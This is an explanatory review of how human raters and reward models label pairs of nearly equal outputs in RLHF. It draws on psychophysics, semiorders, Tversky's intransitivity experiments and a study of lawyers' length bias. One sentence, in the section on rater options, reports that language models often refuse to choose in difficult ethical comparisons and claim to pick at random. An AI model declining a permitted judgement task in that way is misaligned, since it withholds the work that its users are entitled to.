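# How human raters and reward models handle outputs of nearly equal quality

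## Comparing two outputs, and when the difference is too small to see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals they cannot write as a formula, such as helpfulness, which most people can judge by comparing two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which can score a single output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

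The reward model learns about quality from those comparisons, and in many of them the two outputs are about equally good.

### From prompt to label

In a comparison, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater reads both and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of a chat product, or another language model prompted to judge (an LLM judge). Often the task is a forced choice, which means the rater cannot answer "equal".

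Some interfaces let raters do more than pick the better answer. Arena, a public site where users compare models, has a button for a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that has no midpoint and so no tie. Anthropic's raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but its researchers reduced the mark to a binary label for training, with one answer chosen and the other rejected.

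*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) includes some pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preference labels. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" The other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The rater chose the question about running. It is hard to say why, and the dataset doesn't record a reason. The choice is recorded in the same form as it would be if one answer were correct and the other were wrong and dangerous.

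### From labels to a reward model

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every output has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change their difference, so a reward has no meaning by itself.

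The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each labelled pair it scores both outputs, and training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen output already scores well above the rejected one, and large when the scores are the wrong way round. For a single pair it works out as follows, with natural logarithms:

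| Reward gap between the outputs | Probability that the higher-scoring output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If raters split evenly on a pair, the average loss is 0.81 at a score gap of 1.0 and 0.69 at a gap of 0, so training moves the two scores closer together. With a single label, however, the loss falls when the winner's score goes up and the other's goes down, even if the rater had no reason for the choice. For the running-routine pair, Liu and colleagues report an average gap of 0.0027 across ten reward models, which corresponds to a 50.07% probability that the higher-scoring output wins.

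In the last step of RLHF, developers train the language model (the policy) to produce outputs with high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the logistic loss above, but defines an output's reward as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

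### The discrimination threshold

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive physical differences, has dealt with close comparisons since the nineteenth century. Its basic tool is the psychometric function, a curve of how often an observer answers correctly against the size of the difference. Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, write it as

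Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ) f(x)

where x is the size of the difference, f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and γ is the share of correct answers that guessing alone produces. With two options γ is 0.5. The curve starts at 50% for a difference of zero and climbs towards 100%.

The discrimination threshold is the size of difference at which an observer answers correctly a fixed share of the time. Dolhasz and colleagues set that share at 75%, midway between chance and a perfect score. They showed 120 people a photograph beside a copy in which one object was lighter or darker, and asked which was the original. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, with the two images in random order. Every observer saw at least 20 versions of each of 15 photographs, and the researchers fitted a separate curve for each observer and each photograph. The 75% figure is a convention, and observers still do better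 than chance below the threshold.

The Bradley-Terry curve has the same shape. If rewards matched quality exactly, a rater would pick the better output 75% of the time at a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. But a reward gap of 0.1 may mean that two outputs differ very little, or that they differ a lot and the raters were bad at seeing it. Either would produce a 52.5% split, so we can't tell which is true from the choices alone.

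A threshold therefore depends on the rater, the task and the effort the rater puts in. The same pair can be above one rater's threshold and below another's. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that no person would call close. Instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models were right at least 99.9% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini and the base version of Llama-3-8B did no better than chance once the experiment balanced the order of the numbers, because their answers depended only on position.

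The smallest visible difference also depends on the task. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) compares the 75% thresholds of people and an image-based model at judging which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The model's thresholds were close to the human average, and both could detect smaller differences between strong correlations than between weak ones. The task may also matter for LLM judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a ratio that equals 1 when a judge separates quality levels about as broadly as people do. The ratio was between 1.0 and 2.5 for criteria applied to text and between 2.03 and 4.40 for the perceptual quality of images, and larger models were not consistently closer to 1.

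Effort is the factor a labelling project controls most directly, through pay, deadlines and instructions. Nesti, de Winkel and Bülthoff (2017), in *Accumulation of Inertial Sensory Information in the Perception of Whole Body Yaw Rotation*, sat ten blindfolded people on a motion platform, turned them twice, and asked which turn was stronger. Against a reference of 15 degrees per second, the difference needed for about 84% correct answers was 3.42 degrees per second when each turn lasted one second and 2.57 when it lasted five. These thresholds are not directly comparable with the 75% figures. The improvement slowed as the turns got longer, and the thresholds appeared to level off above zero. The model that fit best was a leaky accumulator, in which old evidence fades while new evidence comes in. If that model is right, some differences are too small to detect however long the stimulus lasts.

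The numbers from motion-platform experiments do not carry over to reading. Instructions do seem to work in a similar direction. In visual tasks with moving dots, according to *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, people whose instructions made them more cautious took longer and were more accurate. Raters of text, unlike observers of rotations, can also look things up, and one search may make an otherwise undetectable error obvious.

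### Four cases of "no clear winner"

A rater who hesitates between two outputs may be in any of four situations.

- The outputs are equal in quality. The two questions about running come close to this.
- One output is better, but the difference is too small for this rater to see even with care.
- One output is better, and more checking would show it. Two answers might explain the same tax rule equally well while one of them gives the wrong year. A rater who only reads them sees nothing; a rater who checks the year has an easy decision.
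- Each output is better in a different respect. Another HH-RLHF pair in Liu and colleagues concerns the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. The chosen answer lists several themes and, as printed, breaks off in mid-sentence. The rejected answer has only one theme, poverty, and covers it in full but rambling prose.

Raters can easily see how the two answers in the *Oliver Twist* pair differ, so the difference is not below the threshold. They have trouble deciding how much breadth is worth against completeness, and two raters may each be certain and still disagree. The ten reward models had an average gap of 0.0 on this pair and close to 0 on the running pair, but their gaps varied more on this one, with a standard deviation of 0.36 compared with 0.22. The wider spread would fit a disagreement about what matters, although two examples prove very little.

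The cases call for different remedies. Checking helps when there is an error to find. When the difference is real but tiny, many judgements of the same pair can reveal it. At a reward gap of 0.1, the better output wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes roughly 1,600 independent judgements to bring two standard errors down to 2.5 percentage points, the output's margin over 50%. Neither remedy helps when the outputs really are equal. When the outputs are good in different ways, a developer has to ask about each quality separately or decide which one should count for more.

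A tie button does not distinguish the four cases, because any of them can lead a rater to find neither output better. Asking the same rater again seems more promising, since a rater who values breadth should give the same answer twice and one who is guessing should not. However, a rater who guesses by always choosing the longer answer will also be consistent.

### Why one model's outputs are so often close

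In the standard recipe, which Liu and colleagues set out, the same model generates both answers in a pair from the same prompt, so they differ only because sampling is random. They share the model's knowledge, gaps and style. If one answer misses the point of the question, the other quite likely does too.

If the quality of a model's answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the rater's threshold, about 52% of random pairs differ by less than that threshold. The share rises to 84% if the spread is half as wide and falls to 28% if it is twice as wide. These figures are illustrations based on an assumed curve, not measurements. Existing measurements also suggest that many pairs are close in quality. Ten reward models fitted to HH-RLHF gave many of its pairs an average score gap close to zero.

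Lambert explains that different models have different patterns in their output, and that comparisons work best for training when the outputs come from the model in training or a close relative of it. He adds that there is little public documentation of this. If he is right, developers who compare a strong model with a weak one would get pairs that are easier to tell apart but labels that are less useful for training. He reproduces a pair of completions that ChatGPT once showed him from two of its beta models, and remarks that they are "very close in content".

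Developers can widen the quality gap between two outputs by sampling several answers, having raters score each one, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with a lower one. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the choice depends on what a rater can see.

### Noise or habit

When a forced choice meets a near-equal pair, something other than visible quality has to settle it. Liu and colleagues assume that it is chance: raters who see a tie and have to pick anyway pick each answer equally often. The probability that answer 1 gets the "chosen" label is then

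P(label 1) = P(1 preferred) + ½ P(tie)

If raters forced to choose between tied outputs pick each one half the time, their labels favour no particular kind of answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels still gives the better output a higher reward, but Liu and colleagues prove that it understates the reward gap between a better and a worse output, and that more data does not remove the error.

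Raters may not choose each output half the time when they see no difference in quality. Suppose a rater in this situation chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss on those labels is lowest when the longer answer's reward is 0.41 higher, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. Collecting more labels from that rater makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which no one intended. Position, formatting or tone could have the same effect as length. All of these are secondary attributes, properties other than quality that decide the choice when quality does not. Position, however, can affect the scores only if it correlates with something in the text.

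Research on perception gives reason to doubt that raters who see no difference choose each output equally often. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that observers who must guess when uncertain do so with a bias, and that this bias makes it impossible to separate what they perceived from how they decided. They propose letting observers report indecision as a third option. Their model assumes a zone of uncertainty in which the observer has no preference and guesses, perhaps favoring one side.

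In a rival account, there is no zone of uncertainty, and observers always have some faint impression but set the dividing line off centre. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* tests both accounts on 19 sets of responses that showed a decisional bias, and the rival account fitted better in 18 of them. The dispute matters less for labelling than it might seem, because both accounts predict a lopsided split on equal pairs.

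It is less clear whether more effort would cure such a habit. In *Size Perception Biases Are Temporally Stable*, people who saw circles for longer got better at telling their sizes apart, but their average bias did not change. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* reports strong biases in fast decisions and much weaker ones in slow decisions, regardless of how long the image was displayed. The two findings are compatible if bias depends on time spent deciding rather than time spent viewing. Both come from simple visual judgements, so they only hint that better discrimination and weaker bias need not go together for a rater comparing two paragraphs of text.

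## What a rater can do when no difference is visible

A rater who sees no difference in quality between two outputs can guess, answer "equal" if the interface allows it, or decide by a secondary attribute such as length. Let p₊ be the probability that the rater sees output A as better, p₋ the probability that the rater sees B as better, and p₀ = 1 − p₊ − p₋ the probability that the rater sees no difference. The probability of choosing A is then:

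- if the rater guesses, as Liu and colleagues assume: P(A) = p₊ + ½ p₀
- if the rater answers "equal": P(A) = p₊, and P(equal) = p₀
- if the rater uses a secondary attribute: P(A) = p₊ + s p₀

Here s is the probability that A wins on the secondary attribute. A rater who always picks the longer answer has s = 1 when A is longer and s = 0 when B is longer. A rater who picks the longer answer 60% of the time has s = 0.6 when A is longer and s = 0.4 when B is longer.

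Some raters also guess on pairs that are not close. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases and may state that they are picking at random. They write the probability of choosing A over B as α/2 + (1 − α)σ(r_A − r_B), where α is the share of comparisons in which the rater picks at random with equal odds. α does not depend on the quality gap, whereas p₀ shrinks as the gap grows.

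### Semiorders

Theories of choice usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that a person who is indifferent between x and y and between y and z is also indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. His example is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first has one cube of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes one cube will not want the last cup, which has five.

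In a semiorder, a person prefers x to y only if x's utility exceeds y's by more than a just noticeable difference. Luce lets that difference vary with the level of utility; in the simplest case, it is a constant threshold ε. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the standard assumption about preferences implies that people can discriminate almost perfectly, whereas semiorders allow for imperfect discrimination when options are close.

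A rater who marks A and B as a tie, and B and C as a tie, may still see a difference between A and C, so ties are not transitive. Preferences based on visible differences in quality are. If ε is the smallest difference the rater can see, and A is better than B by more than ε and B is better than C by more than ε, then A is better than C by more than 2ε. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must therefore have decided at least one close pair on something other than quality.

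### Tversky's rule and the three-output cycle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule he named the lexicographic semiorder. A person using it chooses by the more important attribute if the options differ on it by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise chooses by the next attribute. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer ignores IQ differences of up to three points and in those cases chooses the more experienced candidate. Tversky thought the rule was especially appealing when people discriminate poorly on the main attribute, as a rater does with a near-equal pair.

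Suppose, for simplicity, that a rater with a threshold of 0.5 always notices a quality gap above 0.5 and never notices a smaller one. The rater sees three outputs. A has quality 1.0 and 300 words, B has quality 1.4 and 200 words, and C has quality 1.8 and 100 words.

| Pair | Quality gap | Rater guesses | Rater answers "equal" | Rater takes the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | each wins half the time | tie | A wins |
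| B and C | 0.4 | each wins half the time | tie | B wins |
| A and C | 0.8 | C wins | C wins | C wins |

The rater who takes the longer output prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score s can reproduce these preferences, because it would need s(A) > s(B), s(B) > s(C) and s(C) > s(A), which together imply s(A) > s(A). Adding points for length doesn't help, because A would still have the same score in every comparison, while this rater counts A's length when comparing A with B but ignores it when comparing A with C.

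A Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single reward, so it can't fit all three preferences. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, and the rewards then don't reflect even the difference between A and C, which the rater could see. If each of the two close pairs is twice as common as the pair of A and C, the best fit puts A's reward about 0.53 above B's and 1.06 above C's, so the worst output gets the highest reward.

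A rater who guesses can also produce this cycle by chance. With one label per pair, that happens a quarter of the time in this example, so a single cycle in a dataset is weak evidence of a habit.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. Which gamble appeared on the left was random, and they could not answer "equal". He mixed in other gambles, which made earlier choices harder to remember.

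One participant chose the higher prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the gamble with the highest prize over the one with the best odds only 15% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he chose by the prize when the gambles differed little and by the odds when they differed a lot. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

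Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. He rejected it for five of the eight participants and rejected his own rule for one.

Tversky's second experiment is closer to labelling work. Students chose between college applicants using their scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions made intellectual ability the most important factor and warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky screened 36 students and tested 15, matching the differences in ability to their estimated thresholds. Choices were intransitive in 30.7% of the triples of applicants, compared with an expected 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under his rule.

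These results don't show how common the rule is, because he selected the participants and designed the options to expose it. His statistical analysis was also flawed. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report that a corrected test in 1985 found a significant violation for only one of the eight gamblers, while their own more accurate test found three. A Bayesian reanalysis found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests on risky choices and found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Some people do seem to choose in cycles when the options are designed to encourage it, but it is less certain that they do so because of a threshold.

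### Cycles that do not come from thresholds

A person whose preferences change can appear intransitive without ever being so. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine an adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, one on each day. Over the weeks, she chooses place A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

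Mixtures of consistent rankings have a limit, however. For any three options they must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. The rater who always takes the longer output gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which no mixture can produce. A very regular cycle is therefore better evidence of a rule like Tversky's than a weak cycle is. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many earlier datasets and found most of them compatible with changing but transitive preferences. But Ranyard and colleagues report strong Bayesian evidence against the inequality for three of Tversky's eight gamblers and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications.

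Even a stable cycle can arise without a threshold. A person may weigh every difference but give large differences more than proportional weight. The person then chooses a slightly larger prize over slightly better odds, but chooses the better odds when the difference in odds is large. Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simple version of this account to the gambling data, and it did better than the threshold model for about 20% of participants.

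Other cycles come from the options themselves. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible draws, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Anyone who always picks the lottery with the better chance of paying more will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle, known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice.

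Chawla and colleagues tested whether seven open-weight language models make intransitive choices. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the larger of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and four wordings, with repeated samples. If each item has one score and the noise is independent, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated this condition by more than such noise could explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so position bias does not account for them.

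Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model's answers come from several consistent orderings, as the adviser's did. For example, in two of the orderings they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities, while in the dominant one it was forty-first. That looks like confused knowledge about one city rather than an inability to see a small difference. But for Gemma 3 12B, the fit needed only one ordering on three of the four tasks, and the violations there were still significant. Multiple orderings are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also concede that their method cannot distinguish multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and they did not test a threshold rule.

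### Fitting models to cyclic choices

LORI, short for lexicographically-ordered reward inference, fits a version of Tversky's rule to preference data. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give each option several rewards in order of priority. For reward i,

P(A better on i) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))

P(B better on i) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(B) − rᵢ(A) − εᵢ))

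and the remaining probability is that of no significant difference. With two rewards,

P(A chosen) = P(A better on 1) + P(no difference on 1) × P(A better on 2)

This is the formula for a secondary attribute, with p₊, p₀ and s written out. The parameter αᵢ sets how consistent the choices are, and εᵢ is the threshold. When A leads by exactly ε₁, the rater sees it as better half the time. If α₁ε₁ is reasonably large and the rater guessed in the remaining cases, A would win about 75% of the time, the usual convention for a discrimination threshold.

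With α = 10 and ε = 0.5 for both rewards, and length in hundreds of words, the three outputs above still form a cycle in which A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73%, and C beats A 95%.

LORI learns the rewards, the thresholds and the order of priority from the choices, without a starting list of attributes. Hüyük and colleagues first tried it on simulated cancer treatments, where the expert cared about white blood cell counts up to a limit and then about tumour size. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a method with a single reward.

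They then applied it to 2.45 million preferences implied by American liver allocations in 2019. The first reward depended almost entirely on the patient's need and the second almost entirely on the expected benefit. When two patients' needs differed by more than about 65 days of expected survival, practically no difference in benefit could reverse the choice. Under a single reward fitted to the same data, a large enough benefit could outweigh any need. The American system offers livers by need, and clinicians may then turn an offer down to wait for a more beneficial one. These two stages could produce the same pattern, so the 65 days are probably not a limit on what doctors can perceive.

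General preference models can represent cycles without assuming a threshold or an order of priority. Some read both outputs together, but their answers can depend on the order, and ranking many outputs requires a run for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each output a vector. In the two-dimensional case, with vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂),

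P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(a₁b₂ − b₁a₂)

If every b equals 1, the expression in brackets is a₁ − a₂ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the vectors for three outputs have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, the first output beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of 70%. Longer vectors bring that probability closer to 100%, and more dimensions allow any pattern of cycles. On a set of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues' model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than chance.

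A general preference model that reproduces the rater's choices among A, B and C has learned the rater's preference for length as well as the judgement of quality. LORI at least keeps the two in separate rewards, so a developer could drop the reward for length if the fit has separated them correctly.

### Telling a guess from a habit

To find out which rule a rater follows, a researcher needs pairs that seem nearly equal in quality to that rater. The researcher must not choose them by looking for even splits in the rater's own choices, because a rater who always takes the longer answer never splits evenly on such pairs. Quality estimates have to come from another source, such as other raters who had more time and checked the facts.

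The researcher can then show each pair again, once in the same order and once with the order reversed. For near-equal pairs in random order, the rules predict the following:

| What the rater does | Same output chosen on a repeat | Same output chosen after a swap | Longer output chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses fairly | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "equal" | no choice | no choice | no choice |
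| Always takes the first | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always takes the longer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the longer 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60% |

Showing a rater the same pair twice can reveal strong habits but is poor at detecting mild ones. Distinguishing 52% agreement from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 repeated pairs. Counting how often the rater picks the longer output takes only about 100 labels to distinguish 60% from 50%, but the researcher must already suspect that length affects the choice. A rater who picks the same output after the order is swapped may also have seen a small difference in quality rather than followed a habit.

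A regression on the near-equal pairs can separate these influences:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = b₁ × position + b₂ × (length of A − length of B) + b₃ × (quality of A − quality of B)

Position is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. For a rater who chooses either answer with equal probability, all three coefficients are zero. Ranyard and colleagues apply the same logic to choices between gambles. They start with a model where every choice is a coin flip, and accept a more complex one only if it fits significantly better. Longer answers often contain more information, so an error in the quality estimates can look like a preference for length. Using pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other would reduce this problem.

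Running the same regression on pairs with a clear difference in quality shows whether the rater has a threshold. If the rater follows Tversky's rule and uses length only when quality looks equal, b₂ should fall to zero on these pairs. A rater who gives length a fixed weight in every decision will have about the same b₂ in both sets, and a single score can describe those choices.

Researchers should fit the regression separately for each rater with enough labels. If half the raters always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter, the pooled coefficient on length is zero and the raters appear to be guessing, even though each one is consistent.

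## How human raters label near-equal pairs

When two options are identical, any regular pattern in raters' choices must come from something other than a difference in quality. Psychologists have tested for such patterns with identical products, often in ordinary shops. The evidence on model outputs is less direct, because two texts nearly always differ in some way that a reader can notice.

### Choices between identical products

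In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study that they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the full shares, taken from a later article, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. With 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, compared with 13 each in an even split. If each position were equally likely to be chosen, a split this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time.

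Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying without success to influence people through the smell of the garments. In a companion study, 378 people judged four nightgowns that really were different, and they also chose the right-most one too often.

No one in either study mentioned position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. People gave various other reasons instead, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

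Another experiment in the same article illustrates such reasons. Students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but almost none gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

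Labelling projects sometimes ask raters to explain their preferences in writing. If raters are like the people in these studies, they will cite clarity or accuracy even when position or length decided the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study is weaker evidence against introspection than psychologists usually think, because people may observe their own decision correctly without knowing what caused it. Even if that is true, a developer who wants to know whether length affects the labels needs to know the cause.

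### The habit exists, but its direction varies

Other studies with identical products also find uneven choices, though people do not always favour the same position. Christenfeld (1995) counted what shoppers in southern California had taken from supermarket shelves. Where identical products stood in three rows, 52% of the items taken came from the middle row, and where they stood in four rows, 71% came from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the study in Japan and found a preference for the right.

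| Choice | Share taken from each position, left to right | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings, four pairs | 12%, 17%, 31%, 40% | 25% |
| Chopsticks, three bins | 24%, 31%, 46% | 33% |
| Japanese supermarkets, two rows | 46%, 54% | 50% |
| Japanese supermarkets, three rows | 30%, 34%, 36% | 33% |
| Japanese supermarkets, four rows | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% | 25% |

The case with two rows is the closest to a comparison of two outputs, and the bias there was small. Shoppers took 738 items from the right and 620 from the left. The researchers counted gaps on the shelves rather than people, and one shopper may have taken several items, so the result is less certain than the item count suggests.

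Which hand is free can reverse which side people favor. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima's group, participants believed they were in a study of shopping and blood pressure, and wore a cuff on one arm while they picked items from shelves of identical goods. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row and 8% from the left-most, while those who used their left hand took 7% from the right-most and 63% from the left-most.

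Time pressure may also matter. Nakajima and colleagues report that people in an experiment with athletic socks preferred the right only when they were in a hurry, and that another repetition of the stockings study had mixed results.

People running a labelling project cannot assume that raters will split evenly on equal outputs, or know in advance which side raters will favour. Showing the outputs in random order keeps a preference for one side from favouring any particular kind of text, but it does not correct a preference for longer answers.

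### Lawyers comparing outputs of similar quality

Unlike the stockings, model outputs have no obvious measure of quality to check the choices against, so in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created the quality differences themselves. They took 30 legal tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 do each one at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. A prompt set the level for six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

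Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the outputs. On some tasks they had to pick a winner from each of the three possible pairs, and on others they scored each output against a list of criteria. The researchers kept the outputs close in quality. Other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, produced differences that an LLM judge could identify up to 90% of the time, and the researchers thought these might make the comparisons too easy.

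In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. This is below the conventional 75% threshold, so if the levels differ in quality, the typical difference was too small for these lawyers to detect reliably. If the lawyers always chose correctly when they saw a difference and guessed evenly when they didn't, a rate of 66.9% would mean that they saw the difference in 34% of pairs and guessed in the other 66%.

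Lawyers with more experience did not choose the higher level more often. Those with four to seven years in practice chose it 74.3% of the time, and those with 20 years or more chose it 55.7% of the time. The most experienced group had only seven people, and they may have had different ideas about what makes legal work good.

Yang and colleagues also compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who had judged the same task and the same two levels. The choice matched the majority 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers had generally seen different versions of the outputs. Lawyers who judged independently, and who each chose the higher level about two thirds of the time, would match the majority about this often. This agreement doesn't show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to some other property that the higher-level outputs shared.

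### When the weaker output is longer

The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and an excellent output typically had about twice as many words as an intermediate one. A rater with no legal knowledge who chose the longer output two thirds of the time would have done about as well as the lawyers.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent output and replaced the weaker one with a new version from the same model at the same quality setting. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 500, the new version had to have about 1,500. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell sharply:

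| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent output shorter after the change? | Excellent output won before | Excellent output won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | yes | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | yes | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | yes | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that goes with everything else. They assume that the reversal changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

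before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About 66% of the excellent outputs' advantage over an even split was associated with their length, and they would have won 57% of the time with length balanced. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Q is 0.7 to 13.2 points, so apart from length, the lawyers may have seen anything from almost no difference in quality to a moderate one.

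Under a Bradley-Terry model, the same calculation gives a reward gap of 0.56 for length and 0.30 for everything else. A reward model trained on the original comparisons could not separate the two effects, because length and quality almost always favoured the same output.

Yang and colleagues give three reasons for not treating L as a measure of length bias, and so for not concluding that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was bias. First, legal work is often better for covering unusual cases and giving more detail, and both take words. Second, a new version three times as long as the old one may contain useful analysis that the old one lacked, even though the prompt asked for the same quality. Third, the researchers kept only versions that came close to the target length, and this selection could have changed the quality in other ways.

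The lawyers also did not respond in proportion to differences in length. In the original data, they chose the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in word count and in 65.7% of those with the largest, with slightly higher rates in between. If each extra word added a little to an output's appeal, the largest differences should have produced the highest rate. The figures are more consistent with the lawyers noticing which output was longer and paying little attention to how much longer.

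### Answers from people who have no opinion

A rater may also see the difference between two outputs but have no opinion about which is better. Survey researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. People answer anyway because they want to cooperate or do not want to seem ignorant.

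In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF data contains many such answers. They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. These carry some information about what a person values, but they may change with the wording of the question.

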